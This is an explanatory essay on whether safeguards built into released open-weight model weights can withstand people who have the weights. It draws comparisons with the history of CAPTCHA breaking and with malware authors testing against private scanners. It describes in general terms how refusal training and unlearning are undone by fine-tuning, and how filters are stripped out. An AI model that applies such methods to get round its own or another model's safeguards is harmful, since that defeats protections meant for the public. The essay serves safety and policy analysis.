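# Whether safeguards in released model weights can hold against people who have the weights

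## What releasing weights gives away, and what "offense-dominant" means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Together with a short program to run them, they are the whole model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model gets its weights. It first learns to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) across a vast amount of text, and additional training then steers it towards answers that people rate highly. Most of its knowledge comes from the long prediction stage. Refusal training is part of the shorter second stage. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests, which leaves most of its knowledge intact.

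Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of data. It is usually measured in steps, each of which is one update of the weights. Businesses fine-tune models on their own documents. Refusal training is the same kind of operation, so anyone who has the weights can use the same method that put the refusals in. They also start with a model that someone else has paid to train. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and that someone who downloaded it could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour.

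Publishing weights has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study models that would otherwise stay on a company's servers. But it also hands over the safeguards, and people who try to defeat them have mostly succeeded so far. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) notes that some researchers thought the problem intractable, and presents a new training method as a demonstration that progress is possible. Safeguards may have failed because the field is young, as this optimism suggests, or because the problem inherently favours attackers, in which case better techniques would only delay the safeguards' defeat.

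### Which protections survive a release

A company that keeps its weights private can add other protections. It can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, and fix or withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these protections carry over to a model whose weights have been released.

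Filters are separate programs, so a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Seger and colleagues report that doing this for the image generator Stable Diffusion took deleting one line of code. Monitoring and account bans depend on traffic passing through the developer's servers, and a downloaded model sends none. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect a customer's data first, but it can't inspect the data someone uses to fine-tune a downloaded model on their own machine.

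Patches fail for a different reason, which is that a developer can't make people who have the weights switch to a new version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. OpenAI could publish a better version, but as Seger and colleagues point out, people with malicious purposes have every reason to keep using the old one.

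That leaves weight-level safeguards, the protections in the weights themselves, which come in two kinds. One kind suppresses a behaviour, as refusal training does. The knowledge is still in the model, so an attacker only has to make the model stop refusing. The other kind keeps knowledge out of the model by removing material on a dangerous subject from the training data. An attacker then has to find suitable data and train the model on enough of it. Seger and colleagues similarly judged in 2023 that adding dangerous capabilities would be harder than removing a filter.

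Casper and colleagues' survey of the evidence mostly fits this division. Filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains seems to produce more durable safeguards, but filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a co-author of one filtering study said that filtering improved resistance roughly tenfold over earlier methods applied after training. However, a model that lacks the knowledge can still work from a textbook the user gives it.

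"Unlearning" falls between suppression and omission because it tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone state-of-the-art unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Such quick relearning suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model.

### Accidents and attacks

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal signals that weakens a safeguard, and it is sometimes accidental. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts may weaken its refusals without noticing. Refusal removal, by contrast, is deliberate tampering that stops a model from refusing while keeping most of its abilities.

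Safety and security call for different standards of proof. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, separate safety, which has historically dealt with accidents, from security, which deals with adversaries. Accident rates are fairly stable, so a developer can estimate them from data and work to lower the average. Security work starts from the worst case because an adversary looks for the weakest point and exploits it repeatedly. An attacker who controls what triggers a failure can cause it every time, even if ordinary use would cause it only one time in a million.

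Qi and colleagues add that a measure that does badly against attackers can still be worth having because it reduces accidental harm. Refusal training is one such measure. A developer can still help the customer-service firm after release, because the firm would gladly install a repaired model or test its own version before using it. Someone removing refusals on purpose will do neither. Evidence that a safeguard survives ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a reason to expect fewer accidents, but it is very weak evidence that the safeguard would survive deliberate removal, which is what the dispute over structure concerns.

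### Where the term comes from

"Offense-defense balance" is a term from international relations. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) credits the theory to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 about when states can make themselves secure without threatening their neighbours. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reports that nearly all accounts agree on an informal meaning, the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks. Jervis considered both how much a unit of spending buys each side and how much a side gains by striking first. Most later writers kept only the measure based on spending. For example, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the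 defender has deployed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe turn this into a function. Let D be the defender's investment, and let A(D) be the smallest investment that gives the attacker some chosen level of expected success against it. The balance is then

R(D) = D / A(D)

and a larger R means an easier attack. (Many authors put the attacker's cost on top, so that a ratio of 3:1 favours defence.) Because R depends on D, the balance can change as both sides spend more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels the attacker exploits gaps in the defender's coverage. At high levels the defender has covered nearly everything. A wall along an entire border is worth far more than twice a wall along half of it.

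Given that result, an optimist can reasonably argue that weight-level safeguards might be at the low end of such a curve, with the gaps still open. A pessimist would argue that R stays high however large D becomes, and that even new techniques, which would change the function itself, do not lower it. Nobody knows yet whether defenders can close the gaps. Casper and colleagues name several kinds of modification besides fine-tuning and report that researchers have not yet used them adversarially to test tamper-resistant training.

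The idea reached AI through arguments about publishing research. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. AI researchers had been borrowing their answer from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders because the vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, building by building. They tentatively concluded that AI publications would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Seger and colleagues extended the argument to the release of capable models,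 also tentatively, since better defences might be developed. Delivering a fix to released weights looks much more like fixing the locks than updating software.

### A narrower meaning

One fair complaint about the term is that people use it for several things at once. Lohn finds it used to mean the stability of relations between states, spending, the extent of damage, the power to coerce, and plain difficulty or inconvenience, and concludes that a single definition is "probably not feasible or even desirable". The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* uses three imaginary countries to make a related objection, that each pair of rivals and each objective has its own balance, and a wall that improves one balance can worsen another. Experts disagree even within one field. Lohn describes a common belief that cyber conflict favours offence, while Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception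 and Detection*, argues that AI automation will help cyber defenders more than attackers, because attacks need creative deception, which AI models do poorly at.

The complaint has less force when the contest is narrow and the attacker's objective is fixed, as they are here. The attacker wants a model that does what the safeguard is meant to prevent, and does it well enough to be useful. Circumvention cost is the money, time, data and skill needed to get that model. The contest is offense-dominant if this cost is much lower than the cost of building a safeguard that holds, and structurally offense-dominant if the rules of the contest keep it much lower whatever technique the defender uses. Whether society can cope with the resulting misuse is a separate and much broader question. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024)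 addresses that question, with safeguards as one of six elements.

The cost of circumventing a safeguard also needs to be compared with what attackers can spend. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million to build and $50,000 to defeat. The attacker has a twenty-to-one advantage, but the safeguard still stops anyone who has only $5,000. After release, it holds against a given attacker until the cost of defeating it falls within that attacker's budget. Researchers seldom measure any of this in money. They usually measure tamper resistance by counting the fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands before the dangerous capability returns, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains. Steps are easy to count, but the count can mislead because even thousands of steps may take only minutes.

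### Five features that could make the advantage structural

Full access is the most obvious advantage that released weights give an attacker. They have every weight and can measure how each internal part of the model responds, whereas a customer of a closed model sees only its answers.

People who have the weights can also attack the safeguards in private, limited only by the cost of computing, and the developer learns nothing from their failed attempts. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn described an older version of this problem in *Tamper Resistance*, a paper on smartcards and other security hardware. Banks could tolerate a weakness in their security modules because they kept the modules under observation and closely controlled service visits. Makers of pay-TV cards lacked that protection, since an attacker could get many cards and work on them unsupervised.

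The defender cannot update a safeguard after release, so the safeguard has to withstand whatever methods people invent later. Attackers can also get help from newer AI agents. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* warns that these agents can take over engineering work that once required an expert.

The developer also cannot recall the model. This is a separate problem from the lack of updates, because the old version stays in circulation even if the developer publishes a much safer successor.

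Finally, whoever defeats the safeguard can upload the altered weights, and everyone else needs only to download them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat sharing among potential attackers as multiplying the effect of any single discovery. Whether most users can get a model without the safeguard therefore depends on how hard it is to defeat for the most capable person willing to share the result.

Together these features make a structural advantage plausible, but they do not prove one. An encrypted file posted online has all five, yet good encryption holds because the owner keeps the key somewhere else. An open-weight model has to work in full on the attacker's machine, so there is no key to withhold. Casper and colleagues consider publishing models in encrypted form, but the developer would then have to encrypt every input, which is no longer open release in the usual sense, and existing methods can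 only handle models with tens of millions of parameters (individual weights). The nearest equivalent to withholding a key is withholding knowledge, because full access to a model does not reveal a subject it never learned. The structural claim should therefore be strongest for safeguards that suppress a behaviour and weakest for those that leave knowledge out.

### What would count against the claim

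Another broken defence doesn't show whether the field is young or hopeless, because either would produce a long run of them. A defender's own report of success is also weak evidence. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples, while second-party evaluations, run by researchers other than the proposers, put the best results at around several hundred steps. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. If so, no defence can refute the structural claim by being unbreakable, and the argument has to be about how much work it takes to break one.

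The strongest evidence against the claim would be a safeguard that leaves the model useful and that, in second-party evaluation, takes about as many resources to defeat as getting the same capability without the model. A steady trend would also count against it, if successive defences increased the resources needed for circumvention faster than better tools and cheaper computing reduced them.

Older contests over CAPTCHAs and malware detection can help test the explanation, because those defenders could change their defences after release and some could watch the attacks as they happened. If they lost just as quickly, the attacker may well have an advantage, but the defender's inability to update would be a poor explanation of it.

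## CAPTCHAs: how long each design lasted

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to check that a visitor is a person and not a program. Usually the visitor has to retype a line of warped letters or pick photographs from a grid. The tests are meant to stop bots, programs that open thousands of email accounts for spam, fill comment pages or buy up tickets. The website keeps the test on its own server, so it can watch who is attempting the test and replace a broken design, which a developer can't do with model weights it has released.

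### A test that rests on an unsolved problem

In September 2000, Udi Manber, the chief scientist at Yahoo, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University that bots were getting into Yahoo's chat rooms and signing up for hundreds of free email accounts. Manuel Blum, a cryptographer there, and his student Luis von Ahn responded with the CAPTCHA (Robinson, 2002, *Up to the Challenge*). CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The judge in a CAPTCHA is a computer, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

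The theory behind CAPTCHAs came from cryptography. Cryptographers usually can't prove that a code is unbreakable, so they show that breaking it would require solving a problem that experts have long failed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) used an unsolved AI problem instead. They defined an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA as a test that at least a fraction α of people pass with probability greater than β, and for which any program that passes with probability greater than η could be turned into a solution to a hard AI problem. A problem is "hard" if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is hard to find. Reading distorted text was such a problem at the time. They argued that either the test would keep bots out or someone would break it and AI would have advanced.

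The 2003 paper "CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" did not expect any one puzzle to last. It argued that nobody can prove a program will fail a test that people pass, because the human brain is itself a program that passes it. It also noted that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually, and it proposed switching to a different problem whenever one was solved. A visitor has to answer a CAPTCHA within a short time, so a program written next year can't undo the checks a website makes today. The paper contrasted this with encryption, which may have to keep a message secret for years, against programs that do not exist yet.

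Websites could also respond by repeating the test. If the best program passes a test 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts that to 1%. A website can widen any gap between people and programs this way, but the number of rounds it needs grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β and η are their success rates. Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as many rounds, and repetition stops helping once programs pass as often as people do.

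### Yahoo's first design

Yahoo adopted CAPTCHAs in 2000. Its version, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted dictionary word on a cluttered background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed several overlapping words, and the user had to name three of them.

The first, partial crack came from Henry Baird and Monica Chew, who modified ordinary text-reading software so that it defeated Gimpy about 20% of the time. Robinson notes that their program always solved the same images, so the designers could restore the test by leaving those images out.

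Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, broke the design more thoroughly in September 2002, after it had lasted about two years. Accounts of their success rate differ because the programs were still improving. Robinson, writing that November, gave more than 80% for EZ-Gimpy and about 20% for Gimpy. Mori and Malik's final figures, published in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, are 92% and 33%. The 92% comes from 191 test images and is fairly reliable, but the 33% comes from only 24 and is rough. Mori and Malik concluded that Yahoo could no longer use EZ-Gimpy to screen out bots.

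The designers had published the code that generated the puzzles, as their definition of a CAPTCHA required, so Mori and Malik could make as many test images as they liked and work on them without Yahoo's knowledge. This put them in much the same position as someone who has a model's weights, except that Yahoo could still change the test.

Blum was delighted, since he meant his project to prompt this kind of progress. Manber was less pleased, saying that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done." Malik doubted that anyone would easily design a character-recognition CAPTCHA that lasted long.

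### Three "unbreakable" designs

In November 2007 the programmer Jeff Atwood called the CAPTCHAs of Google, Hotmail and Yahoo "unbreakable" on his blog, Coding Horror. He reported in a 2008 post, *CAPTCHA is Dead, Long Live CAPTCHA!*, that all three had been broken.

Some of the evidence came from bots that spammers were running. Virus Bulletin's *Evading CAPTCHA* (2008) relays an analysis in which bots trying to open Gmail accounts succeeded about one time in five. In February 2008, a security firm saw a bot succeed in 30% to 35% of its attempts to open Windows Live accounts. These reports show that bots were getting past the CAPTCHAs, but they don't establish that software was solving them. Yan and El Ahmad (2008), in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, note that the Windows Live bot got its answers from a remote server, where low-paid workers might have been typing them.

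Yan and El Ahmad's own result is better evidence about software. Microsoft had used its CAPTCHA since 2002, and its designers had revised it over the years, aiming for no automated attack to succeed more than once in 10,000 attempts. In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad tested a program on 500 fresh examples and estimated that an attack using it could succeed more than 60% of the time. They measured only one of the task's two stages and took the success rate for the other from earlier research. They told Microsoft in September 2007 and, at its request, kept the result confidential until April 2008.

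Yan and El Ahmad also estimated success rates of about 60% against a CAPTCHA that Yahoo used until March 2008 and 8.7% against Google's. Yahoo dropped the design after their warning, and they report that Google appeared to have fixed the flaw they had used. They found critical flaws in Yahoo's replacement within a week of its release, and put the success rate against it at 25.9%.

It is hard to determine how long these designs lasted. Atwood guessed that Google's design was two or three years old when it was broken. Microsoft's CAPTCHA was more than five years old by the time of the tests, but Yan and El Ahmad attacked a newer version.

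### Solvers that worked on any design

In 2008 attackers usually tailored each attack to one design. Atwood therefore argued that a website should imitate the best CAPTCHAs without copying them, because few people would bother to write a program for a design that protected little of value. The "ridiculously simple" comment protection on his own blog had survived for that reason. Yan and El Ahmad doubted that anyone could build a single attack for all text CAPTCHAs, because there were hundreds of variations. Replacing a broken design was a reasonable defence as long as each new one forced attackers to start again.

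In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tested one tool on 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites. As far as they knew, nobody had reported breaking any of the 15. The tool succeeded at least 1% of the time on 13 of them and at least half the time on five. For seven of them, they did not have to write a new algorithm. The two it did not break were Google's own CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA, a service that supplied CAPTCHAs to several hundred thousand websites.

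The 2011 study also gave designers advice, such as varying the number of characters and their sizes. Bursztein and colleagues later warned on the paper's web page that general solving methods had made both its attacks and its advice obsolete.

In *The End is Nigh* (2014), the work behind that warning, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues trained a single program on eight CAPTCHA designs in turn without adjusting its settings. It solved between 5% (Yahoo) and 55% (Baidu, the Chinese search company) of the puzzles. Two of the services had redesigned their CAPTCHAs since 2011, so the study also shows how much a redesign helped by then. reCAPTCHA had distorted its text more aggressively, and the program's success rate went from 22.7% to 22.3%. Baidu had switched to hollow letters, and the rate rose from 39% to 55%.

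*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), by Google researchers, describes a neural network built to read house numbers in street photographs. It also transcribed the hardest text from Google's own reCAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. An outsider would have found this hard to copy at the time because the training set held millions of CAPTCHA images. Five years later, researchers in China and Britain had a program that needed much less effort. Technology Times reported that they tried it on CAPTCHAs from 50 popular websites and that on most of them it succeeded more than half the time, taking about a twentieth of a second.

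Image puzzles were also broken. According to Bursztein and colleagues, researchers broke Asirra, which asked users to tell cats from dogs, less than a year after its release. Google introduced image puzzles in December 2014 with the service now known as reCAPTCHA v2. It later replaced simple pictures with complicated everyday scenes, which defeated most existing image classifiers until researchers turned to newer methods. *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"* (Searles and Tsudik, 2023) lists a published attack on these puzzles with 85% accuracy. Plesner and colleagues then solved all of them in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024).

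| Design | In use from | Published break | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 2000 | September 2002 | 92% (Mori and Malik) |
| Microsoft, text | 2002, with later revisions | April 2008 | over 60%, estimated (Yan and El Ahmad) |
| Google, text | about 2005 or 2006, by Atwood's guess | 2008 | 20% for bots in the field (Virus Bulletin); 8.7%, estimated (Yan and El Ahmad) |
| Yahoo, new text design | March 2008 | 2008; flaws found within a week | 25.9%, estimated (Yan and El Ahmad) |
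| reCAPTCHA, 2011 text | 2011 or earlier | 2012 | 40%, by another team (Bursztein and colleagues) |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 text | 2013 or earlier | 2014 | 22% (Bursztein and colleagues) |
| reCAPTCHA v2, images | December 2014 | by 2023 | 85% (Searles and Tsudik); 100% in 2024 (Plesner and colleagues) |

These dates give only upper limits on how long each design kept bots out, because spammers don't publish their attacks and researchers often wait for the company to respond before publishing theirs. The intervals are also too uneven to show a trend. Better technique still made some difference. By 2013, most leading CAPTCHAs crowded letters together until they overlapped, and this method withstood years of attacks before a general solver defeated it.

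### Why a low success rate is enough

A program that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. A 20% success rate, though poor for most software, is enough for someone opening accounts in bulk, because it means five attempts per account and failed attempts cost almost nothing. A 1% rate means 100 attempts, and Microsoft's target of 0.01% means 10,000.

Spammers usually work through networks of computers they have taken over, so their attempts come from many addresses at once. If a spammer controls 10,000 such computers and each makes one attempt, a 20% success rate yields 2,000 accounts, 1% yields 100, and 0.01% yields one. Atwood thought even a 5% success rate would be seriously concerning, and Mori and Malik made the same point about their 33% on Gimpy, since a computer could flood a website with thousands of requests.

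Bursztein and colleagues counted a design as broken once a program solved 1% of its puzzles. They considered a target of 0.01% too ambitious, because even random guesses sometimes succeed. They also noted that the raw success rate can understate how well an attack works. Websites usually limit attempts from each internet address, so a sensible attacker attempts only the puzzles the program can probably solve.

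The 1% threshold is meaningful only in light of those limits on attempts. A website that allows unlimited attempts is vulnerable at almost any success rate, while one that allows three per address forces the attacker to keep finding new addresses. The expected number of successful attempts is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts, and the attacker can study only the puzzle offline, not the limit.

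### Harder puzzles also stop people

Designers could make CAPTCHAs harder as solving programs improved, but people still had to be able to solve them. A common design goal was for at least 90% of human attempts to succeed. Yan and El Ahmad found that crowding letters together, which made Google's and Yahoo's text harder for programs, also produced ambiguous shapes ("rn" looks like "m"). Such shapes appeared in about 6% of Google's puzzles in 2007 and about 10% of the puzzles in Yahoo's new design.

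To measure the trade-off, Bursztein and colleagues made puzzles at eight letter spacings, from letters set side by side to letters overlapping by seven pixels. They gave 2,000 puzzles at each spacing to paid workers online and ran their program on the same eight variations. No spacing produced a gap between people's success rate and the program's that was wide enough to rely on. Overlap alone could push the program's success rate close to zero, but by then people were solving fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

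By 2023 people had fallen behind on most kinds of CAPTCHA. Searles and Tsudik had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use, and compared the results with published attacks:

| Type | People: time | People: accuracy | Bots: time | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
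| hCaptcha, images | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |

The comparison between bots and people is rough. The bots' figures come from separate papers, some of them years old, and the services may have changed their CAPTCHAs since. The people were paid workers who had agreed to solve CAPTCHAs, so ordinary visitors might well do worse. Still, the results suggest that harder puzzles would help little. AI systems have also become much better at interpreting images since then, so in 2026 solving a puzzle is by itself weak evidence that a visitor is human.

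CAPTCHAs can annoy people, but not bots, into leaving a website, and a shop or ticket seller loses a sale whenever a customer leaves. In a second study by Searles and Tsudik, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) gave up before the end. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating an account were more than twice as likely to leave as those asked only to solve them. Some of the dropout had nothing to do with the puzzles, since many people left before solving even one.

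A CAPTCHA is therefore vulnerable even if its designer can update it, because it has to stay easy for people, and programs keep getting better at tasks that people find easy. Yahoo replaced its design in March 2008, but this delayed attackers only briefly.

### What it costs to hire people instead

An attacker doesn't need a program that can solve CAPTCHAs. Solving services, which Searles and Tsudik liken to sweatshops, pay people very little to solve them in real time. The attacker's bot forwards the puzzle, a worker types the answer, and the bot continues. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama and colleagues found prices of around a dollar per thousand solved puzzles.

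That price limits how much protection any puzzle can give. At a dollar per thousand, a spammer can buy a million solutions from human solvers for about $1,000, even if no program can read the puzzle. A designer can make the puzzle slower to solve, and therefore somewhat more expensive, but can't make it impossible for paid solvers without shutting out real visitors too.

Cheap labour also limits what a technical break is worth. A perfect solver would save that spammer at most $1,000, less the cost of writing and running it. Bursztein and colleagues justified publishing their general method in 2014 on the grounds that reproducing it would be complicated and would cost more than hiring cheap labour. The date of a published break is a poor guide to when a website lost its protection, because anyone with a little money could already get past the puzzle. A good free solver mainly extended that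 ability to people with less money.

CAPTCHAs could still be worthwhile, because a cost of a tenth of a cent per attempt makes spam unprofitable for anyone who earns less than that from it. Atwood quoted the security researcher Gunter Ollmann, who thought CAPTCHAs had become largely irrelevant against profit-driven attackers and suggested keeping them as a small "speed-bump" for unsophisticated ones.

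### What the websites kept on their servers

Google kept reCAPTCHA after its network learned to read the text. The 2013 paper maintains that the network's 99.8% accuracy did not make the service less effective against abuse, because reCAPTCHA had become a "risk analysis engine" that used many cues from the user besides the typed answer. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but it did redesign the service on that basis. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, announced that distorted text was no longer a dependable test by itself and that most people would now only have to tick a box. The system assessed a visitor's behaviour before, during and after the tick, and set a puzzle only when it was unsure. In one week, more than 60% of the WordPress traffic that went through reCAPTCHA, and more than 80% of the traffic at the online shop Humble Bundle, got through without a puzzle. These figures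 don't measure how many bots the system caught.

In 2017 Google dropped even the checkbox for most visitors (The Next Web, 2017). Plesner and colleagues found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 still relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to judge whether a user was human. They also found no significant difference in how many puzzles people and bots had to solve to pass.

Risk analysis depends on secrecy, which departs from the original idea of a CAPTCHA. Von Ahn and colleagues insisted that a CAPTCHA's code should be public and that its security should not depend on a secret database or secret code. Searles and Tsudik call the name CAPTCHA a misnomer partly because nobody outside the company can inspect how the system identifies a bot. Bursztein and colleagues also observed that judging visitors by reputation takes a large user base and extensive knowledge of network behaviour, so only large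 providers can do it.

Behavioural checks can also be broken. The published attack on the checkbox succeeded every time, and Searles and Tsudik conclude that behavioural CAPTCHAs can no longer tell people from bots any better than puzzles can. They recommend that websites replace all the current kinds with something new, especially for account creation and ticket sales. They may be right about any single visit, but a provider sees many visits. An attacker who needs 10,000 accounts has to look human 10,000 times to a system that can compare the attempts and change its rules between them. Testing individual visits doesn't measure that advantage, and neither Google nor its critics have published figures that would settle its size.

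## Malware detection: a defence the attacker can study at home

Antivirus software has to run on the customer's machine, unlike a CAPTCHA, which stays on the website's server. People who write malware (viruses, spyware, ransomware and other harmful programs) can buy a copy and revise a new program until the copy no longer detects it. Of the attackers in older security contests, their position is the closest to that of someone who holds a model's weights. The main difference is that the antivirus vendor can update its customers' copies. Malware detection therefore gives some idea of how much private study helps an attacker when the defence keeps changing, and of what happens to a defence that stops changing.

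### How a detector works

The oldest method compares each file on the machine with a long list of signatures, which are byte patterns or whole-file fingerprints that analysts have taken from known malware. Matching is fast and rarely flags a harmless file, but someone has to catch a sample first, and an altered version may no longer match. Heuristics, which are hand-written rules about suspicious traits, can catch malware that no analyst has examined.

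Learned classifiers replace the hand-written rules with a trained model. The developer collects programs already labelled harmful or harmless, turns each into a list of numbers, and trains the model to tell the two groups apart. DREBIN, an Android detector from 2014 that researchers still use for comparison, records which permissions an app requests, which system functions it calls and which network addresses it contains. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) used 1,461,078 such yes-or-no features per app. Other detectors run the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and record what it does. This is slower, and it misses behaviour triggered only by conditions that never arise in the sandbox.

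Antivirus vendors need automation because of the volume of files. VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, processes around 1.8 million samples a day, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The antivirus products use a mixture of signatures, heuristics and machine learning.

A detector also has to avoid false alarms, since most programs are harmless. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, trained a classifier that caught 94.5% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. Suppose a company scans 100,000 new files and 100 of them are malicious. The classifier would catch about 94 of the 100 and raise 999 false alarms. The company could demand stronger evidence before flagging a file, but it would then miss more malware.

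*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the same trade-off in a simulation of a large company's network. Signatures found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When analysts could tolerate only 100 a day, signatures found 1%. This limit helps attackers, because the vendor can't set its threshold for suspicion very low, and malware only has to stay below it.

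### Private testing as a service

Malware authors test their work before releasing it. *Trident* (2026) cites research finding that they often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, review the results and revise the code until no product detects it. Legitimate scanners share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so some criminals pay for a private scanner.

Ruslans Bondars ran Scan4you, a malware-testing service, from at least 2009 until 2016. It had thousands of users and promised not to share their files with antivirus companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cyber-Criminal Residing in Latvia Convicted*. One customer tested malware there that was later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers, and the theft cost one retailer roughly $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that connected directly to Scan4you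 and went on to infect more than 11 million computers. These are prosecutors' figures, and they don't show how much of the damage depended on the testing.

Dutch, American and Finnish authorities took down a similar service, AVCheck, in May 2025, after it had operated for more than a decade (Uren, 2025). Dutch police called it one of the most widely used of its kind, according to INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that the operation also targeted "crypting" services, which hide malware from antivirus programs.

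Malware authors with a private copy of a scanner can test against it unseen, just as people with a model's weights can test its safeguards. But malware that evades the private copy may still be caught, because it has to run on the machines of victims who want protection and accept updates. An attacker with an open-weight model wants to use the same copy they study, so they only need to defeat its safeguard once.

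### What Cohen proved

No detector can be perfect, as the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that "infects" other programs by modifying them to include a version of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose someone has a perfect detector D, a procedure that examines any program and always correctly answers whether it is a virus. Someone else can then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

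- If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D was wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is a virus and D was wrong again.

D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist. The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

The problem remains when a detector watches what a program does instead of examining its code. Cohen pointed out that a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable software) meets the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) covers Cohen's theorem and a second result, that undetectable viruses exist.

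The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It doesn't establish how many real programs a detector will get wrong, or how much work it takes to write a virus that the detector misses. A detector that made one mistake in a billion files would be consistent with the theorem and far better than anything on sale. A detector can also catch every virus by flagging every program, if its user accepts the false alarms. Cohen recommended a compromise in which the detector flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses in order to catch many others.

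Cohen also observed that for any particular virus there is a detection scheme that can catch it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that can evade it. Whoever moves second therefore has the advantage. An antivirus vendor can move second whenever it catches a new sample, and its next update will detect that sample everywhere, but the developer of an open-weight model always moves first. Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep evolving against each other, with the result "unclear in all but the simplest circumstances", so how well detection works has to be measured.

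### How quickly an unchanged detector goes out of date

Researchers can measure the value of updates by withholding them. They train a classifier on programs from one period, leave it unchanged and test it on later ones. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

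It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means no errors.

After published F1 scores for Android malware detectors reached 0.99, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues asked in *TESSERACT* (2018) whether the problem was really solved. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, close to their estimate for Android apps in general. They first tested DREBIN and a second detector, MaMaDroid, in the customary way, mixing apps from all dates and holding back a random tenth at a time. DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. This method inflates the scores because malware comes in families, so the training data will probably include a relative of nearly every test sample, sometimes one that appeared after the sample itself.

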